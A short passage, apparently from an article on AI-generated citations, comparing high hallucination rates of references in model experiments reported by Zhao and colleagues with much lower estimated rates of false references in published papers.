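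The same caution applies to published papers. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models hallucinated 19.9 to 91.4 per cent of the references they generated, but their own estimates for published references are all below 2 per cent. Authors still find most references without a chatbot, and they remove some of the false ones it generates before anyone else sees them.
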